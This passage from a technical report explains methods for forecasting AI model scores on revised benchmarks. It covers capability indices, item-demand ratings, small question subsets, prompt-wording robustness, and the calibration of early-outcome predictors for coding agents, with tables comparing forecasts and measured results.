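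Several of the revised benchmarks in earlier sections kept items that could serve as anchors. METR kept 102 tasks unchanged in its January 2026 revision, though it replaced the software that runs them. The second version of FrontierMath has 203 problems that Epoch AI didn't need to correct. ARC-AGI-3 has no items in common with ARC-AGI-2, because it consists of games rather than grid puzzles.

### One ability from many benchmarks

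A forecaster can also do without shared questions if enough models have taken several benchmarks each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The formula resembles an item response model, but it treats a whole benchmark as one question. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark have a score, and the formula can estimate the rest. Ho and colleagues set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to fix the zero point and the units. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the first GPT-4 has 1.60, so the formula predicts scores of 93% and 83% on WinoGrande.

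The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to more data, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty. Epoch AI also raises scores on version 1 to allow for faulty problems. On Tier 4, where it estimates the error rate at 40%, it divides scores by 0.6.

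That correction is a forecast that can be checked against version 2. On Tier 4, the corrected score was 13.5 points too low for GPT-5.5 and 4.4 points too high for Google's AI co-mathematician.

### How well one number predicts

The formula's average R² was 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. These figures are for the scores that Ho and colleagues used to fit the formula, so errors on new scores would probably be larger.

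A better test used METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the link between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, then checked it on the others, where R² was 0.85. Combining benchmarks clearly helped, since the median R² was 0.62 among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than giving every model the average time horizon. The fitted formula for the time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability. The table compares its results with METR's own estimates, though some of the models in it may have been used for fitting.

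| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original estimate | METR's revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 h 1 min | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1 h 48 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min | 60 min |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 min | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |

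The formula's estimates for the OpenAI models are reasonably close to METR's, but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is only half of METR's original figure. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the formula also underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It overestimated several Claude models on GeoBench, where models work out where a photo was taken. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern, so no single number can describe both kinds of model.

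Comparing models with people makes the problem more obvious. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score nearly 100% on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models have done the opposite. A single index can't rank people above those models on the first test and below them on the second, so the project estimates four skills, though each estimate is based on fewer scores.

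Epoch AI acknowledges that its index can underrate specialised models and overrate those whose developers have optimised for popular benchmarks. A model's value may also change when Epoch adds new benchmarks, even if the model has no new scores. Because the method works with whole benchmarks, the index also depends on how publishers group questions into them. If a publisher split one benchmark at random into two and reported both, the same questions would have roughly twice the influence on the index without adding any information.

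### The flat part of the curve

A deliberately hard new version is the most difficult to forecast, because early results hardly constrain the formula. If the best current model scores 2%, the benchmark could have α = 2, or it could be easier and have α = 4. For a future model that is better by one unit of capability, the forecast is 13% in the first case and 53% in the second. Running more models that score near zero wouldn't show which α is right. One unit was a little less than two years of progress at the rate of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues estimated.

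For the same reason, they also expect their estimates to overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecasts too low. No leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, but one reached 100% eight months later.

Forecasting how capable future models will be adds another error. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date because it came just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This made the test hard, and the method did fairly well.

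### Predicting each question from its demands

The last method predicts question by question whether a model will answer correctly, and can work before any model has taken the new test. ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is the best-known example. An AI rater uses written rubrics to score each question on demands such as how much specialist knowledge or how many steps of reasoning it requires. A predictor then learns from a model's past answers how the model's chance of success falls as each demand rises. It can then estimate the model's chance of answering each new question correctly from that question's ratings.

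A simplified case with two demands shows how this produces a forecast. The success rates come from one model's answers on the old version.

| Type of question | Success rate | Share of old version | Share of new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both demands | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| High on calculation only | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| High on knowledge only | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| High on both demands | 35% | 10% | 30% |

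Multiplying each success rate by the matching share and adding the results gives 74.5% on the old version and 60.5% on the new one. The forecaster can predict this 14-point drop without running the model again, and can attribute it to the change in shares.

The method assumes that the scales capture everything that makes a question hard for the model. Ratings of calculation and knowledge would have been little help with ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules of a game by acting. The ratings also don't account for memorisation. A model trained on the old questions would have inflated success rates in every row, and the forecast for the new version would be too high. If a model does much worse on new questions than on old ones with the same ratings, a leak of the old questions is therefore a plausible explanation.

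### Ranking models from a few questions

Several recent studies have tested predictions on data not used to make them. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined methods that replace a large benchmark with a small selection of its questions. They had answers from up to 470 models. They used some of the models to select the questions and the rest to test whether the selection ranked pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. For each method, they looked for the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which the selection ranked the better model first at least 80% of the time.

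With 10 questions, the best method was to pick ones that represent clusters of similar questions. It could reliably rank models only if they were at least 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) or 6.5 on GPQA. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the minimum was 6 points, although the paper's abstract gives 4. With 10 random MMLU questions, models had to be 20 points apart. At around 250 questions, random sampling was about as good as careful selection, and every method could rank models 2 points apart.

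Models with similar scores are hard to rank even with somewhat larger selections of questions. No selection of 25 questions could reliably rank two models within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of pairs among 32 chat models of the same size were that close.

Yauney and colleagues also split each benchmark in half, selected questions from one half and predicted rankings on the other. The limits were almost the same on the unseen half when they selected from a whole benchmark, but rose modestly when they selected separately for each subject. Both halves came from the same source, so neither result shows how the selections would do on a new version.

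### Fresh tasks from the same recipe

Shahidi and colleagues ran a slightly harder test by drawing fresh tasks for Benchmark Factory's five coding benchmarks. For each benchmark, they recorded beforehand which side they expected to win in two comparisons: GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 at high against low reasoning effort. The expected winner led in 9 of the 10 comparisons. The exception was the GPT comparison on a benchmark with only 42 tasks, where the two models had different results on just four. Across all five benchmarks combined, GPT-5.5 led by 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9).

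Scores and gaps were much less stable than the order. In October 2026, Shahidi and colleagues reran three of the original models on new tasks for one of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 35% to 64%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 59% to 65%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 59% to 71%. The order by average marks was still as expected, but the two 4.6 models' 24-point lead over Opus 4.5 shrank to 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 7 points for Sonnet 4.6. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's 29-point rise, given samples of 96 and 52 tasks. The harness had also changed, so the new tasks may not be the cause.

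### New wordings of the same questions

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested model rankings by changing the instructions rather than the questions. They ran 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They did this with no solved examples in the prompt, then with two. They called a lead certified only if it was statistically clear both with and without the examples, after allowing for all their comparisons.

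Li and Ni certified a winner in 93 of 105 pairs of models. They then wrote four new wordings, and only one of the 93 leads reversed. In a broader check on four benchmarks, they certified leads with two of the wordings and tested them on the other two. Of those 1,324 leads, 34 (2.6%) reversed.

The certification rule explains much of this success, since it leaves out the close pairs most likely to change places. A complete ranking was far less reliable. Li and Ni also calculated a range of plausible ranks for each model, and every model's rank fell within its range in at most two of six tests on unseen wordings.

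Adding solved examples changed scores more than rewording did. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed by 16.6 with two. Llama recovered most of its lost accuracy when the same examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, so the format had caused most of the drop. Even though the questions were the same, a forecast based on the results with no examples would have been badly wrong about the results with two, and vice versa.

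### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

Coding agents are expensive to test, so some researchers try to predict early in a run whether it will succeed. They can then stop runs whose outcome is nearly certain. This is safe only if the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence should be correct.

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) checked such a predictor on 4,989 runs of SWE-bench Verified by ten agents. Cao tested it on each agent after training it only on the other nine. Of the 2,822 runs the predictor stopped early, 93% turned out as predicted. But when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, it was right only 78% of the time, with an average confidence of 97%. Adjusting for GPT-5 mini's overall success rate left a gap of about 14 points between confidence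 and accuracy. For predictions of failure by Claude Opus 4.6, the adjusted gap was about 11 points.

Both errors stayed consistent within the benchmark when Cao changed the agents used for training, moved the stopping threshold or split the tasks into halves. For GPT-5 mini, the gap was 12 points on one half and 15 on the other. Someone who had measured the error on half the tasks could have corrected for it on the rest.

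It is unclear whether the correction would work on another benchmark. Cao trained a new predictor for TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. For GPT-5 mini, the predictor never reached the confidence needed to predict success, so no error could be measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times, with a gap of 6 points (95% interval −11 to 26). This interval is consistent both with no error and with the same error as before.

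### Errors inside and outside the original source

Some of these studies let us directly compare forecasts for the same source with forecasts for a different source or different conditions. The first row uses the experiment in which Recht and colleagues retrained one ImageNet model on different random splits.

| Forecast | Same source | Different source or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Off by about 0.1 points on random splits | Off by about 8 points on the rebuilt test |
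| Tumour detection by models with a score of 95% | About 95% on other samples from the same hospitals | 50% to 95% at a new hospital |
| Which of two models leads on ARC-Easy | 1 of 93 certified leads reversed with new wordings | 5 of 105 pairs clearly reversed when the prompt included two examples |
| Confidence error for Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 and 11 points on two halves of SWE-bench Verified | Between −11 and 26 points on TerminalBench |

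The usual standard error covers only the middle column. The error in forecasting a score on a new version has to be estimated from earlier models scored on both versions, by measuring how far their new scores fell from the forecast. If there are ten such models and their new scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% range for an eleventh model is about 7 points either way, twice the margin between two random sets of 1,000 questions. This range applies only to a model that scores near the middle of the ten. A new leading model usually scores above all of them, where the range is wider and where the newer multilingual models deviated from the old line.
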